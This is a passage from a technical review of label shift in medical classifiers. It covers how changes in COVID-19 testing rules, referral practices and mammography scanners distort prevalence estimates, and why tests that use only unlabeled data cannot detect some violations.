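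*The role of children in the spread of COVID-19* (Dattner, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that Israel's general policy until the end of May was to approve tests only for people who had at least one listed symptom and had either been in close contact with a confirmed case or returned from abroad. *A nationwide analysis of population group differences in the COVID-19 epidemic* (Muhsen, Na'aminh and colleagues, 2021) reports that by June, Israel offered tests to contacts whether or not they had symptoms, to find infected people who could spread the virus without feeling ill.

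The records from the narrow period look odd beside the rule:

| Recorded feature | Tested positive (8,393) | Tested negative (90,839) |
|---|---|---|
| Cough | 48.2% | 11.8% |
| Fever | 44.5% | 4.8% |
| Headache | 20.6% | 0.07% |
| Sore throat | 14.0% | 0.11% |
| Shortness of breath | 10.2% | 0.08% |
| Known contact with a case | 48.2% | 1.6% |

At most 17% of uninfected people had any of the five recorded symptoms, and the share was that high only if none of them had more than one. Some probably had other symptoms, and Zoabi and colleagues list further grounds for testing, such as living in certain areas or being at high risk of complications. But they also say that staff recorded symptoms more fully for people who tested positive. According to Dattner and colleagues, this happened because investigators asked people with a positive result about their symptoms as part of tracing the infection.

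The inputs in these records therefore depend partly on the label, because somebody filled them in after seeing it. A model can learn to treat a recorded headache as a sign that an investigator called. At a test site, before any result exists, far more than 0.07% of uninfected people would report a headache, so the false-positive rate would rise even if the disease and the rule stayed the same. As a useful check, Zoabi and colleagues dropped the three most lopsided symptoms and still got an AUC of 0.86, but the remaining features may have some of the same bias.

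They also argue that the data have "no referral bias", since nearly everyone tested had an indication for testing. But for estimating prevalence, requiring an indication creates bias, because it makes tested people differ from the general population, where Zoabi and colleagues propose to use the model. The model's eight features also omit two of the grounds for testing, area and risk of complications, except to the extent that an age of 60 or over is a proxy for risk.

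*Anosmia, ageusia, and other COVID-19-like symptoms* (Sudre, Keshet and colleagues, 2021) dates the broadening of Israel's symptom criteria to 1 June 2020, when loss of smell or taste entered the criteria. Across its surveys in three countries, people with this symptom had about 17 times the odds of a positive test. Zoabi and colleagues note that the ministry's records did not include it, so testing depended on an unseen symptom, as in the worked example.

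Grushka-Cohen, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for optimizing COVID-19 testing policy*, trained one model on Israeli tests from weeks 10 to 12 of the year and another on weeks 21 to 23, then used both to rank the people tested in weeks 24 to 26. The later model found more of the infected people among the few thousand ranked highest, and the earlier model found more when more people were included. Grushka-Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to policy. But infections had also fallen and begun rising again between the two periods, so the comparison shows that the relationship between features and test results changed but doesn't isolate the cause.

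### Positivity, symptoms and age under different rules

Israel's test positivity from April to July 2020 depended heavily on whose tests were counted. Sudre and colleagues report 4.0% for all tests nationally, 11.7% in a Facebook survey that asked only people with symptoms about testing, and 0.24% in a voluntary online questionnaire. Iceland used different testing rules at the same time, and Grushka-Cohen and colleagues cite positivity of 13.3% for targeted tests, 0.8% among people who accepted an open invitation, and 0.6% in a random sample.

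*PCR testing of traced contacts for SARS-CoV-2 in England* covers 2.1 million tests of contacts from January to July 2021. More than 60% of contacts with symptoms tested positive throughout, while the rate among contacts without symptoms settled at 15% to 20% from April. Overall positivity fell as the share without symptoms rose. If the two rates were fixed at 60% and 18%, a drop in the share with symptoms from 70% to 40% would alone lower overall positivity from 47% to 35%.

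Symptoms among the infected change as well. In the German city of Regensburg and its surroundings, Lampl and Salzberger (2020), in *Changing epidemiology of COVID-19*, compared people who tested positive from March to June 2020 with those who did so from mid-August to early October:

| Among people who tested positive | March to June | August to October |
|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | 14.4% | 55% |
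| Fever | 38% | 17% |
| Cough | 42% | 14% |

A classifier based on fever would have lost more than half its sensitivity. If its false-positive rate had stayed the same, the confusion-matrix estimator with the spring sensitivity would have returned less than 45% of the true autumn prevalence, whatever that rate was. Broader testing probably explains part of the change, but people testing positive in the second period were also younger, and younger people tend to have milder disease. Extensive testing alone can produce a similar figure. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (2020) reports that 318 of the 619 cases found on the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship had no symptoms.

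The effect of testing rules on the age of cases is harder to separate from the effect of the epidemic itself. Greene, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Decreasing median age of COVID-19 cases in the United States*, compared results from a national reference laboratory in March and April 2020 with results from June and early July. The median age of people who tested positive fell from 40.8 to 35.8. Among Utah patients, the median fell for outpatients but rose from 50.0 to 55.8 for inpatients. They reason that a true shift of infection toward the young would have lowered both medians, and conclude that wider testing of mildly ill or asymptomatic people, who tend to be younger, explains the trend.

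Their own figures make this doubtful. The inpatient comparison is based on only 39 and 47 people. Dividing each age group's positive results by its positivity rate gives the number of people tested. By that calculation, the share aged 60 or over rose from about 17% to 27%, so the tested population got older even though the infected people in it got younger. Positivity among children tripled from 3.3% to 10.0%, which wider testing of healthy children would not cause. Infection probably did spread among the young, while more uninfected older people got tested.

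Label shift fails for a classifier that uses age, because the age distribution changed within each class. Between the two periods, the share aged 60 or over fell from 16% to 13% among people who tested positive and rose from about 17% to 28% among those who tested negative. In *RLSbench*, which introduces a benchmark covered later, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) use COVID-19 as their example of why label shift can fail even for disease prevalence. They note that positivity changed at the same time as the age of infected people, treatment protocols and the virus itself.

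Symptom rankings were more stable than error rates. Sudre and colleagues found a similar order across surveys and countries, with loss of smell or taste first and fever second, although the strength of each association varied with the breadth of the testing criteria. A model used only to rank people may therefore keep working after a change in testing rules that makes it unsuitable for estimating prevalence.

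### Referral and triage in hospitals

*Universal screening for the SARS-CoV-2 virus on hospital admission* gives a real example like the fever one. On 27 April 2020, a 1,000-bed academic hospital began testing every patient on admission, and clinicians recorded who had symptoms. Over three weeks, 67 of 420 patients with symptoms (16%) and 12 of 1,335 without symptoms (0.9%) tested positive, for an overall rate of 4.5%.

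If the hospital had tested only patients with symptoms, it would have found a prevalence of 16% among them. As a classifier, "has symptoms" had a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 21% among all admissions. Because every patient tested under a symptoms-only rule has symptoms, applying these error rates would give an estimated prevalence of 124%.

A referral rule doesn't break label shift for every classifier. Suppose a hospital sends patients with a suspected leg clot to ultrasound only if their D-dimer blood test is abnormal. In the deep vein thrombosis cohort described earlier, this rule would raise prevalence among the referred patients from 22% to 30%. D-dimer would then be useless as a classifier, since every referred patient has an abnormal result. Label shift could still hold for software that reads only the ultrasound images. It holds if the images are unrelated to the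 D-dimer result among patients with a clot, and also among patients without one, because p(x|y) for the images then stays the same. If larger clots are both more likely to raise D-dimer and easier to see, the rule removes some patients with small clots, and the software's sensitivity rises.

When the label is a patient's prognosis, hospital practice can affect it. *Prognosis Prediction in Covid-19 Patients from Lab Tests and X-ray Data* (2020) compared patients from a phase of high infection with patients from a moderate phase. Mortality was about twice as high in the first group, and for many laboratory tests, the mortality associated with a given range of values also differed. Label shift would also produce such a difference, but it would change the odds of death by the same factor at every value. The paper points to other influences, namely the number of patients in the hospital, the availability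 of intensive care beds, new therapies and growing clinical knowledge. These can change whether a patient with given test results survives, so p(y|x) may shift even if the mix of patients arriving does not.

### When the deployed tool is part of the rule

A classifier's scores can also determine who enters its data. Grushka-Cohen and colleagues propose that health services rank candidates for COVID-19 testing by a risk score, use most tests on those with the highest scores and keep a portion for random sampling. In the Israeli records, the 5,000 people with the highest scores each week, roughly a tenth of those tested, accounted for 66.6% of the week's positive results. This figure covers only people tested under the existing rule, so it doesn't measure how many infected people in the population the score would find.

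Without the random portion of tests, the data would soon become uninformative about people below the score's threshold. If only people above it take a test, every tested person is flagged, so s and f both equal 100% and the denominator s − f in the confusion-matrix estimator is zero. Retraining doesn't help, because no results come from people below the threshold, so the tests would miss the virus spreading in a group that the score ranks low. Grushka-Cohen and colleagues compare this to the "filter bubble" of recommendation systems, and draw on experience with database security, where monitoring only the activity that experts consider risky has the same flaw. They did not run the scheme in an epidemic, so their argument for this feedback effect is strong but untested in that setting.

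Random sampling works because it makes the selection probability known. In the fever example, 20% of people without fever took a test, so each one tested stands for five people. Weighting them by five gives 50 + 5 × 10 = 100 infected people out of 1,000, the correct 10%. The same correction applies to the controls in a case-control study. The correction requires that every kind of person have some chance of a test, and a threshold alone gives some people no chance.

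A tool that triggers treatment changes the labels. Suppose a hospital's alert system flags 80 of the 100 patients who would deteriorate without treatment, and 90 of the 900 who would not. Doctors treat every flagged patient, and treatment prevents half of the deteriorations among them. Then 60 patients deteriorate, 40 of them flagged. Measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, and the false-positive rate rises from 10% to 14%, because the 40 patients whom treatment saved count as false alarms. A hospital auditing the tool on these figures might conclude that it had got worse and switch it off.

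Unlabeled data cannot reveal this change because treatment comes after the flag. The inputs look the same as before, and the system still flags 17% of patients. The confusion-matrix estimator still returns 10%, the share who would deteriorate without treatment, but only 6% actually deteriorate. To detect the difference, the hospital needs a record of which alerts led to treatment.

### Records that reveal a change in the rule

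Guideline dates are the easiest evidence to use. Meurisse, Lajot and colleagues (2021), in *One year of laboratory-based COVID-19 surveillance system in Belgium*, list ten national testing strategies between the start of the epidemic and January 2021, including these:

| Date (2020) | Who could take a test in Belgium |
|---|---|
| 11 March | Hospitalized patients with acute respiratory symptoms; healthcare workers with such symptoms and fever |
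| 8 May | Everyone with symptoms that fit the case definition |
| 12 June | Also high-risk contacts of a case |
| 13 July | Also travelers from high-risk areas |
| 21 October | Contacts and travelers without symptoms no longer eligible |
| 23 November | Contacts and travelers without symptoms eligible again |

The testing rules changed in October because tests were in short supply, not because of anything about the virus. Laboratories were processing up to 80,000 tests a day, and reported cases peaked six days after the change. A symptom classifier validated in September, when many tested people felt well, would have been applied to a very different population in early November and another one in December. Anyone who knew the dates of the rule changes could have known, without any new labels, to measure its error rates again.

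Test volumes can reveal changes in who gets tested that do not appear in any guideline. Greene and colleagues report that daily tests in the United States rose from about 35,000 in March 2020 to 676,000 in July. That is far too fast for the tested population to have stayed the same. New kinds of test site can also reveal such changes. *Lessons Learned From an Analysis of the Emergency Medical Services’ COVID-19 Drive-Through* reports that Israel's emergency service sampled 931,074 people at drive-through sites between March and October 2020, more than half of them through mobile units at 194 locations. But volumes can stay flat while the tested population changes, for instance if a hospital replaces one group of referrals with another of the same size.

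The reason for each referral is the most useful thing to record. With it, a health agency could estimate prevalence separately among people with symptoms, contacts and travelers, as with dense and other breasts in mammography, provided the error rates within each group stay the same. *The evolving usefulness of the Test-Negative Design in studying risk factors* (2021), which concerns studies that compare people who test positive with people who test negative, recommends recording why each person sought a test and using the reason in the analysis.

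These records are a better guide to the testing rules than to who was tested in practice. Israel's health ministry recorded the reason for each test as contact, travel or "other", but it listed a known contact for only 1.6% of the people who tested negative, at a time when contact was one of the main routes to a test. The dates of national rule changes also miss local exceptions. In the city of Bnei Brak, the district physician approved tests for whole households once one member was a suspected case, while the national rule still required a symptom. A classifier used there in April 2020 would have been used on many people without symptoms about two months before the national guideline changed.

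## A test of label shift that needs no new labels, and what it cannot see

Guideline dates and referral records reveal only the changes that somebody wrote down. A hospital can also check the label-shift assumption against its unlabeled target data, because the assumption limits how those data can be distributed. If each class looks the same as before, the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes:

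q(x) = π × p(x|y=1) + (1 − π) × p(x|y=0)

for some prevalence π between 0 and 1. The two class-conditional distributions come from labeled source data and q(x) comes from unlabeled target data, so π is the only unknown. If no value of π makes the two sides equal, label shift does not hold.

Suppose a classifier gives each patient a low, middle or high score, with these shares in the source data:

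| Score | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The middle score is equally common in both classes, so under label shift 20% of target patients must have it, whatever the prevalence. If 40% of target patients score low, 30% middle and 30% high, the assumption has failed. The confusion-matrix estimator then gives different prevalence estimates depending on which scores the hospital counts as positive. Counting only high scores gives (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1) = 33%, while counting middle and high scores gives (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. Under label shift the two would agree, apart from sampling error.

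### The mixture test

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn this idea into a significance test, and write that they knew of no other test of the assumption. Their test uses a score g(x), a single number that someone computes from the inputs, such as a classifier's predicted probability. The analyst computes the cumulative distribution of the score (the share of cases at or below each value) for source positives, source negatives and target cases. The test statistic is the smallest distance between the target curve and any mixture of the two source curves:

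T = min over p of d(p × F₁ + (1 − p) × F₀, F_target)

Here F₁ and F₀ are the curves for source positives and negatives, p runs from 0 to 1, and d is a distance such as the Kolmogorov distance, the largest vertical gap between two curves. In the three-score example, the closest mixture has p = 0.42 and its distance from the target curve is 0.05, so T = 0.05.

Sampling error makes T larger than zero even when label shift holds, so Vaz and colleagues simulate how large T gets in that case. They smooth the source scores of each class into a density and estimate the target prevalence. They then draw new samples of positives and negatives from the two densities, and a new target sample from a mixture of the densities at the estimated prevalence, each the same size as the real one. They compute T on this simulated data, where label shift holds by construction, and repeat the process many times.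 The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the real one. The simulation redraws the labeled samples too, so the p-value accounts for sampling error in both the source and target data.

Smaller violations take more data to detect. If the hospital knows the source shares exactly, it needs about 130 target patients for an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the middle share is 30% rather than 20%. It needs about 3,200 if the middle share is 22%.

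The hypothesis behind the test is weaker than label shift. It requires only that the score have the same distribution within each class in source and target data, which Vaz and colleagues call weak prior shift. This is enough for estimating prevalence. Their ratio estimator replaces the flagged rates in the confusion-matrix formula with average scores:

π = (target average − average of source negatives) / (average of source positives − average of source negatives)

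When the score is 0 or 1, this is the formula from before.

### Where the test has power and where it has none

Vaz and colleagues tried the test on four kinds of simulated scores. In each, 20% of source cases and 60% of target cases were positive, and positives had the same scores in both. Only the target negatives changed, according to a parameter γ:

| Setting | Positives | Source negatives | Target negatives | Assumption holds at |
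|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Normal, mean 2 | Normal, mean 0 | Normal, mean γ | γ = 0 |
| Exponential | Exp(5) | Exp(1) | Exp(γ) | γ = 1 |
| Gaussian-exponential | Exp(1) | Normal, mean 1 | Normal, mean γ | γ = 1 |
| Beta | Beta(1, 10) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(γ, 1) | γ = 1 |

At the 5% level, the test rejected about 5% of the time where the assumption held, as it should. Where the assumption was false, its power was high at most values of γ but dropped at some.

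In the Gaussian setting this happens at γ = 2. The target negatives then have the same score distribution as the positives, so every target case looks like a source positive, and a mixture with p = 1 fits perfectly. The ratio estimator returns a prevalence of 100% when the true prevalence is 60%, and the test rejects no more often than it would under label shift. The same happens in the exponential setting at γ = 5. It does not happen in the other two settings, because no value of γ gives the target negatives the same distribution as the source positives.

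An estimated prevalence of 100% would alert most users anyway. Violations that produce a believable estimate are more dangerous, and these simulations provide little evidence about them because the positives never changed.

### Tests that assume label shift

Several methods for "detecting label shift" don't test whether the label-shift assumption holds. Lipton and colleagues proposed one of them, Black Box Shift Detection, alongside BBSE. It assumes that p(x|y) is fixed and tests whether the class priors changed. Under that assumption, and if the confusion matrix is invertible, the source and target priors are equal exactly when the classifier's outputs have the same distribution on both datasets, so a user can compare the two sets of outputs with an ordinary two-sample test.

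They tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, by removing some of the fives from the training and validation data. With half of the fives missing, the test on classifier outputs detected the change more often than a leading two-sample test on the images. The power of the classifier-output test grew as they trained the classifier longer.

A rejection from this test shows that the outputs changed, but attributing the change to prevalence requires assuming label shift. Lipton and colleagues note that covariate shift and other changes can also cause a rejection. Vaz and colleagues likewise note that earlier tests, including one by Saerens and colleagues, assume label shift, whereas their own test checks whether that assumption is reasonable.

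Some newer methods also take the assumption as given. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) treats detection as testing whether the source and target data have equal class shares. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) presents a test that can use unlabeled cases. When testing for a change in class priors, it requires a fixed p(x|y), so that any change in the inputs must come from the priors. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) checks a proposed correction against target labels as they arrive, so it belongs with the labeled-sample methods covered later.

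### Three explanations of a 41% flagged rate

The classifier in the opening section had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%. It flagged 41% of patients in deployment, which gave an estimated prevalence of 30%. At least two other explanations fit just as well:

| Explanation | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift holds | 30% | 90% | 20% | 41% |
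| Cases are milder | 42% | 70% | 20% | 41% |
| More healthy people resemble the ill | 10% | 90% | 35.6% | 41% |

If the source prevalence was also 10%, the source flagged rate was 27%, and the black-box test would detect the rise to 41%. Under the third explanation, a user who assumed label shift would then wrongly conclude that the disease had become more common.

The mixture test cannot distinguish the three explanations either. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) shows that, under label shift, a classifier's flagged rate is a linear function of prevalence, which here runs from 20% when nobody is ill to 90% when everybody is. Every flagged rate in that range fits some prevalence, so with a yes/no output the test can detect a violation only if the rate falls outside the range. In the French cervical smear study, the referral clinic's flagged rate was above the range set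 by the error rates from routine screening in the ordinary clinical reading, but within it in the second reading, where the mixture test would have passed an estimate that was 21 points too high.

### Why no test on unlabeled data can do better

Every test that uses only labeled source data and unlabeled target data has the same limit. Label shift can fail in a target population B even if B's input distribution is still a mixture of the source class distributions. It can also hold in another population A with the same input distribution, if A's class prevalences equal the mixture weights. These tests can't distinguish A from B because the data they use have the same distribution in both cases.

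An analyst has a labeled source sample and an unlabeled target sample, whose joint distribution is the same whether the target population is A or B. A test uses only these samples, and perhaps some random draws, so it rejects equally often in both cases. If it rejects at most 5% of the time whenever label shift holds, then it rejects at most 5% of the time in A, and therefore in B. This is true for samples of any size, so more unlabeled data cannot help.

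In the example with three scores, suppose the target positives are milder, and 25% of them score low, 20% middle and 55% high. The negatives have not changed, and the true prevalence is 40%. The target scores are then

- low: 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.52
- middle: 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20
- high: 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.28

A mixture of the source classes at 30% prevalence has exactly these shares. The middle score occurs in 20% of patients, as label shift requires, so the test passes and the hospital estimates prevalence at 30% when it is actually 40%. The test cannot detect the violation because three-quarters of the milder positives score like source positives and a quarter score like source negatives. A larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. With 10,000 target patients and exact source rates, the 95% interval would run from about 28.5%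 to 31.5%.

Such blends are plausible. In the *Helicobacter* study, an infection with too few bacteria for the pathologist to find looked the same under the microscope as no infection. Whenever a larger share of ill patients have no visible sign of disease, the positives become a blend of the old positives and the old negatives.

Unlabeled data cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift in such cases either. Suppose that the source prevalence was 10%. All four populations below have target scores of 52% low, 20% middle and 28% high:

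| Explanation | Prevalence | Positives (low / middle / high) | Negatives (low / middle / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 30% | 10 / 20 / 70% | 70 / 20 / 10% |
| Milder positives | 40% | 25 / 20 / 55% | 70 / 20 / 10% |
| Covariate shift | 15% | 5 / 13 / 81% | 60 / 21 / 19% |
| Only the negatives changed | 10% | 10 / 20 / 70% | 57 / 20 / 23% |

*Exact fit of simple finite mixture models* (Tasche, 2014) relates the label-shift and covariate-shift estimates. If label shift holds, the covariate-shift estimate captures only a fraction of the true change in prevalence. That fraction is the variance of the predicted probabilities in the source data divided by the variance of the labels. In this example it is about 0.25, so the covariate-shift estimate moves a quarter of the way from 10% to 30%, which is 15%. As the classifier improves, the fraction approaches 1 and the two estimates get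 closer.

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) observes that the choice of technique depends on verifying how the source and target distributions relate. The table shows that unlabeled data cannot always establish that relationship. Any rule that assigns each input a probability of disease defines a possible target population with the same inputs, so without further assumptions every prevalence is possible. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, writes that one cannot meaningfully predict the target labels or their distribution without assumptions about the shift. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, conclude that any method for adapting a classifier fails in some setting, because it has to assume some link between source and target data.

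Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related limit on reliability within each class. They study classifiers that return a list of plausible labels, which should include the true label for a fixed share of cases in every class, say 90%. They construct two target populations with the same inputs. In the first, one class occurs only where the classifier recognizes it easily, while in the second it also occurs where the classifier recognizes it poorly. A method without target labels cannot tell the two populations apart, so to include the class often enough in the second, it must return needlessly long lists in the first. Han and colleagues point out that assuming label shift would rule out some of these populations in advance, so their result does not conflict with methods that rely on that assumption.

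### What finer scores and more features add

A finer score gives the test more to check. With two classes, a yes/no output has no constraint beyond the range of possible flagged rates. Three scores add one constraint, which in the example fixed the middle share at 20%, and ten scores add eight. In general, the number of constraints is the number of possible outputs minus the number of classes, provided that no class's distribution is itself a combination of the others. (Estimating the class shares requires this condition too, as *Robust Label Shift Quantification* notes.)

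Splitting a disease into subtypes therefore leaves fewer constraints for testing label shift. The three-output classifier in the earlier example on mild and severe disease could recover the correct prevalence when the mix of subtypes shifted. But with three outputs for three classes, no constraint remained for testing whether the subtypes themselves still looked the same. A user would notice a problem only if an estimated share came out negative. To recover the prevalence and also test the assumption, a developer needs more outputs than classes, counting each subtype and the healthy group as a class.

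The *Helicobacter* data suggest how much a more detailed output can add. If the Portuguese error rates had applied in Mozambique, and the pathologists had made no false-positive diagnoses, about 5% of the infections they found there would have been of mild density. Instead, 13 of 63 (20.6%) were mild, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The density grades would therefore have shown that something was wrong without any PCR tests, even though the yes/no result gave a believable estimate, but the grades would not have shown how many infections the pathologists missed.

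A second measurement can reveal a violation that a score misses. Suppose a blood marker is raised in 60% of source positives and 5% of source negatives, but in only 30% of the milder positives in the target population. At the true prevalence of 40%, it is raised in 15% of target patients, which gives a prevalence estimate of (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 18%. The score gives an estimate of 30%, so at least one estimate must be wrong. But if a quarter of the milder positives resembled source negatives in every respect, the marker would be raised in about 46% of them and would also give 30%. Additional features help only if the milder positives do not look like the same mixture of source positives and source negatives in those features too.

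Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that handles many features and classes at once. The user estimates the importance weights q(y)/p(y) with BBSE, gives each source case the weight of its class, and compares the weighted source data with the target data using a kernel two-sample test. This test measures the distance between the average features of two datasets, where the features can include nonlinear functions of the inputs. If label shift holds, the two datasets should look alike, and the distance should be about as large as sampling error and error in the weights would produce. The weighted source data is the same kind of mixture as in the test of Vaz and colleagues, but its class shares come from the confusion matrix instead of the closest fit. Lipton and colleagues described this check in an appendix and did not include it in their experiments. A medical imaging pipeline in the next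 section applies similar logic.

Adding features can make the test less useful. Lipton and colleagues cite work showing that two-sample tests lose power quickly as the number of dimensions grows, which is why they test classifier outputs instead of raw images. A very detailed comparison may also reject label shift because of differences that do not affect the estimate, such as a new image border that the classifier ignores. A reasonable set of features is a classifier score split into several bins and a few findings that are likely to change with severity or with the mix of competing conditions.

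### Reading a rejection or a pass

A rejection shows that the score's distribution within at least one class has changed, but not which class or how much the estimate is off. With a very large target sample, the test will reject even when the differences are too small to matter. In the first example, where the middle share was 30%, the estimates of 33% and 50% give some idea of the possible error, but the true prevalence could be outside that range.

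A rejection also doesn't prove that expectation-maximization (EM) is wrong, since EM needs only the ratio of the two class-conditional densities to stay the same. Tasche shows that some pair of densities with the original ratio nearly always fits the target data exactly. With two classes, such a pair exists when the ratio p(x|y=1)/p(x|y=0) and its inverse both average more than 1 over the target inputs. For the target scores of 40% low, 30% middle and 30% high, the averages are 2.5 and 3.1. EM returns a prevalence of 40.5%, and the matching densities give 8.75% of positives low scores, 30% middle scores and 61.25% high scores, with the figures reversed for negatives. High scores are still seven times as common among positives as among negatives, and the only change from the original densities is that more patients in both classes have middle scores. Poorer image quality might produce such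 a pattern. EM could therefore be right here even though label shift is false, but unlabeled data cannot confirm that it is.

A rejection can also come from a class that did not exist in the source data, such as pneumonia from a new virus. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) proves that the class shares are identifiable in this case only if there is a region of the inputs where the new class never occurs and the known classes can still be told apart. Suppose that 50% of target patients are negative, 30% have the known disease and 20% have a new one that always scores high. The scores are then 38% low, 16% middle and 46% high, and the problem is detectable from the middle share. An estimate from the high scores alone would put prevalence at 60%. If the hospital knows that the new disease never scores low or middle, it can use those two shares to correctly estimate that 50%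 of patients are negative and 30% have the known disease, which leaves 20% with the new one. The hospital would have to learn this about the new disease from another source, such as laboratory studies of the virus.

A pass is weaker evidence than a rejection because the test cannot detect some violations. Suppose a hospital thinks label shift has a 50% chance of holding, and that if it fails, the violation is equally likely to be a blend, which the test cannot detect, or a change that the test detects 80% of the time. A pass at the 5% level then raises the probability that label shift holds from 50% to only 62%. With unlimited target data, the test would catch every detectable change, but a pass would still raise the probability to only 67%.

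Good published results for an estimator do not rule out the violations of label shift that this test misses. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* points out that most reported results for the confusion-matrix method came from controlled settings where the researchers had created label shift themselves.

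## New scanners in chest X-ray, mammography and eye screening

One explanation of the 41% flagged rate was that prevalence had stayed at 10% while more healthy people had come to resemble the ill. A new scanner can cause this overnight. An image x depends on the patient's anatomy a and on the device that records it, so

p(x|y) = Σ_a p(x | a, device) × p(a|y)

Replacing the device or updating its software changes the first factor. That factor applies to patients with and without the disease, so acquisition shift changes p(x|y) for every class. Mammograms differ visibly between manufacturers. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* compares example images from four manufacturers. Hologic's emphasize sharp features the most, and Siemens's emphasize soft features the most.

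Suppose a new scanner raises the classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 93% and its false-positive rate from 20% to 26%. At a true prevalence of 10%, the classifier flags 32.7% of patients. Using the old rates, the confusion-matrix estimator then estimates prevalence at 18%, which is wrong but plausible.

The worst case is a classifier that learned to recognize the scanner instead of the disease. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied a COVID-19 classifier whose positive and negative training X-rays came from different hospitals. They used an image generator to remove the signs of COVID-19 from chest X-rays while keeping traces of the hospital, such as the markers radiographers place on the film. The classifier still called the edited images positive. At a new hospital, the share of X-rays it flags would depend more on local equipment and habits than on infection.

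### One threshold on three mammography machines

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial cancer detector on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening program that used three kinds of machine. The software gives each examination a score from 0 to 100. With a single threshold of 23 for all machines, they found:

| Machine | Examinations | Cancers | Flagged | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
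|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 11,773 | 0.63% | 23.5% | 90.5% | 23.1% |
| GE | 5,136 | 0.41% | 22.7% | 90.5% | 22.4% |
| Philips | 5,764 | 0.61% | 5.0% | 65.7% | 4.6% |

Cancer was about equally common among the women examined on Siemens and Philips machines, but the software flagged almost five times as many women on Siemens. Scores were lower on Philips in both classes. The median score was 3 on Philips and 10 on Siemens for all examinations, and 28 and 75 for the cancers that screening found. Adjusting for age, breast density and family history left a gap of about 10 points in the average score, so differences between the women explain little of it. The manufacturer says it trained the software mostly on Siemens, GE and Hologic images.

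A screening program that validated the software on Philips machines and then bought Siemens ones would see the flagged rate rise from 5.0% to 23.5%. Under label shift, this would mean that prevalence had risen to (0.235 − 0.046) / (0.657 − 0.046) = 31%. Moving from Siemens to Philips would give an estimated prevalence of −27%. Anyone who knows how rare breast cancer is in screening would reject both figures, but an estimate of 31% for pneumonia in an emergency department might seem plausible.

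Prevalence is hard to estimate here even when the machines are similar. The false-positive rates on Siemens and GE differ by less than one percentage point, yet applying the Siemens error rates to the GE examinations gives an estimated prevalence of −0.6% instead of 0.4%. When a disease affects six women in a thousand, a small change in how often the software flags healthy women can shift the estimate more than the cancers do.

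### Sharper images and shifted thresholds

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) measured the same effect with their own detector in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. They chose its threshold on 3,221 British screening cases from Hologic machines, at the point where sensitivity equaled specificity, and then applied it to images from three other makes of machine. Judged by AUC, the detector still ranked cancers above healthy breasts about as well on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially on each.

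They report Youden's index, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate (s − f), the denominator of the confusion-matrix estimator. On IMS Giotto machines in Hungary, it was 0.295 at the old threshold and 0.651 after they corrected the scores. On Siemens and GE machines, the correction left it almost unchanged, at about 0.60 and 0.64, although the balance had been off there too, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate had moved by similar amounts in the same direction. If both rise by 3 points, the flagged rate rises by 3 points, and with s − f at 0.60 the prevalence estimate rises by 5 points, whatever the true prevalence.

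A software change alone can do this. When Roschewitz and colleagues sharpened the Hologic images to imitate an update by the manufacturer, the balance changed suddenly. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found a real example in three years of data from a British regional program. After a software upgrade on the mammography equipment, the share of women an AI tool would have recalled for more tests roughly tripled. With a separate threshold for each software version, the tool would have recalled 277 of the 303 women with cancers found at screening.

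Predicted probabilities are no more reliable than thresholds on a new scanner. In the 2023 study, the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) was 0.13 on the reference machine and 0.29 on a new one. Expectation-maximization uses those probabilities, so the error would affect its estimates too.

The correction in the 2023 study, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, needs no labels. It maps each score from the new scanner to the score at the same rank on the old one, so that the two distributions match, and 250 to 500 new cases are enough to fit it. Roschewitz and colleagues state that this requires prevalence to be roughly the same on both scanners. The method therefore makes the opposite assumption to label shift, because it treats every change in the scores as an effect of the scanner, while BBSE treats every change as an effect of prevalence.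 If the 41% flagged rate came from a real rise in prevalence to 30%, alignment would bring it back to the original 27%, and the confusion-matrix estimator would then return the old prevalence of 10%.

### A procedure for telling the causes apart

Choosing the right correction therefore requires knowing what changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure that uses no target labels. It compares a labeled reference set, on which the developer validated the classifier, with a batch of new images, and reports no shift, prevalence shift, covariate shift (the paper's term for any change in the images, including a new scanner) or mixed shift.

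1. Test the outputs and the features. For the outputs, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the predicted probabilities for each class. For the features, a neural network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and a kernel two-sample test compares the 32 main components of those lists. If no test is significant, after a correction for running several tests, the verdict is no shift.
2. Estimate the class shares in the new images, on the assumption of label shift.
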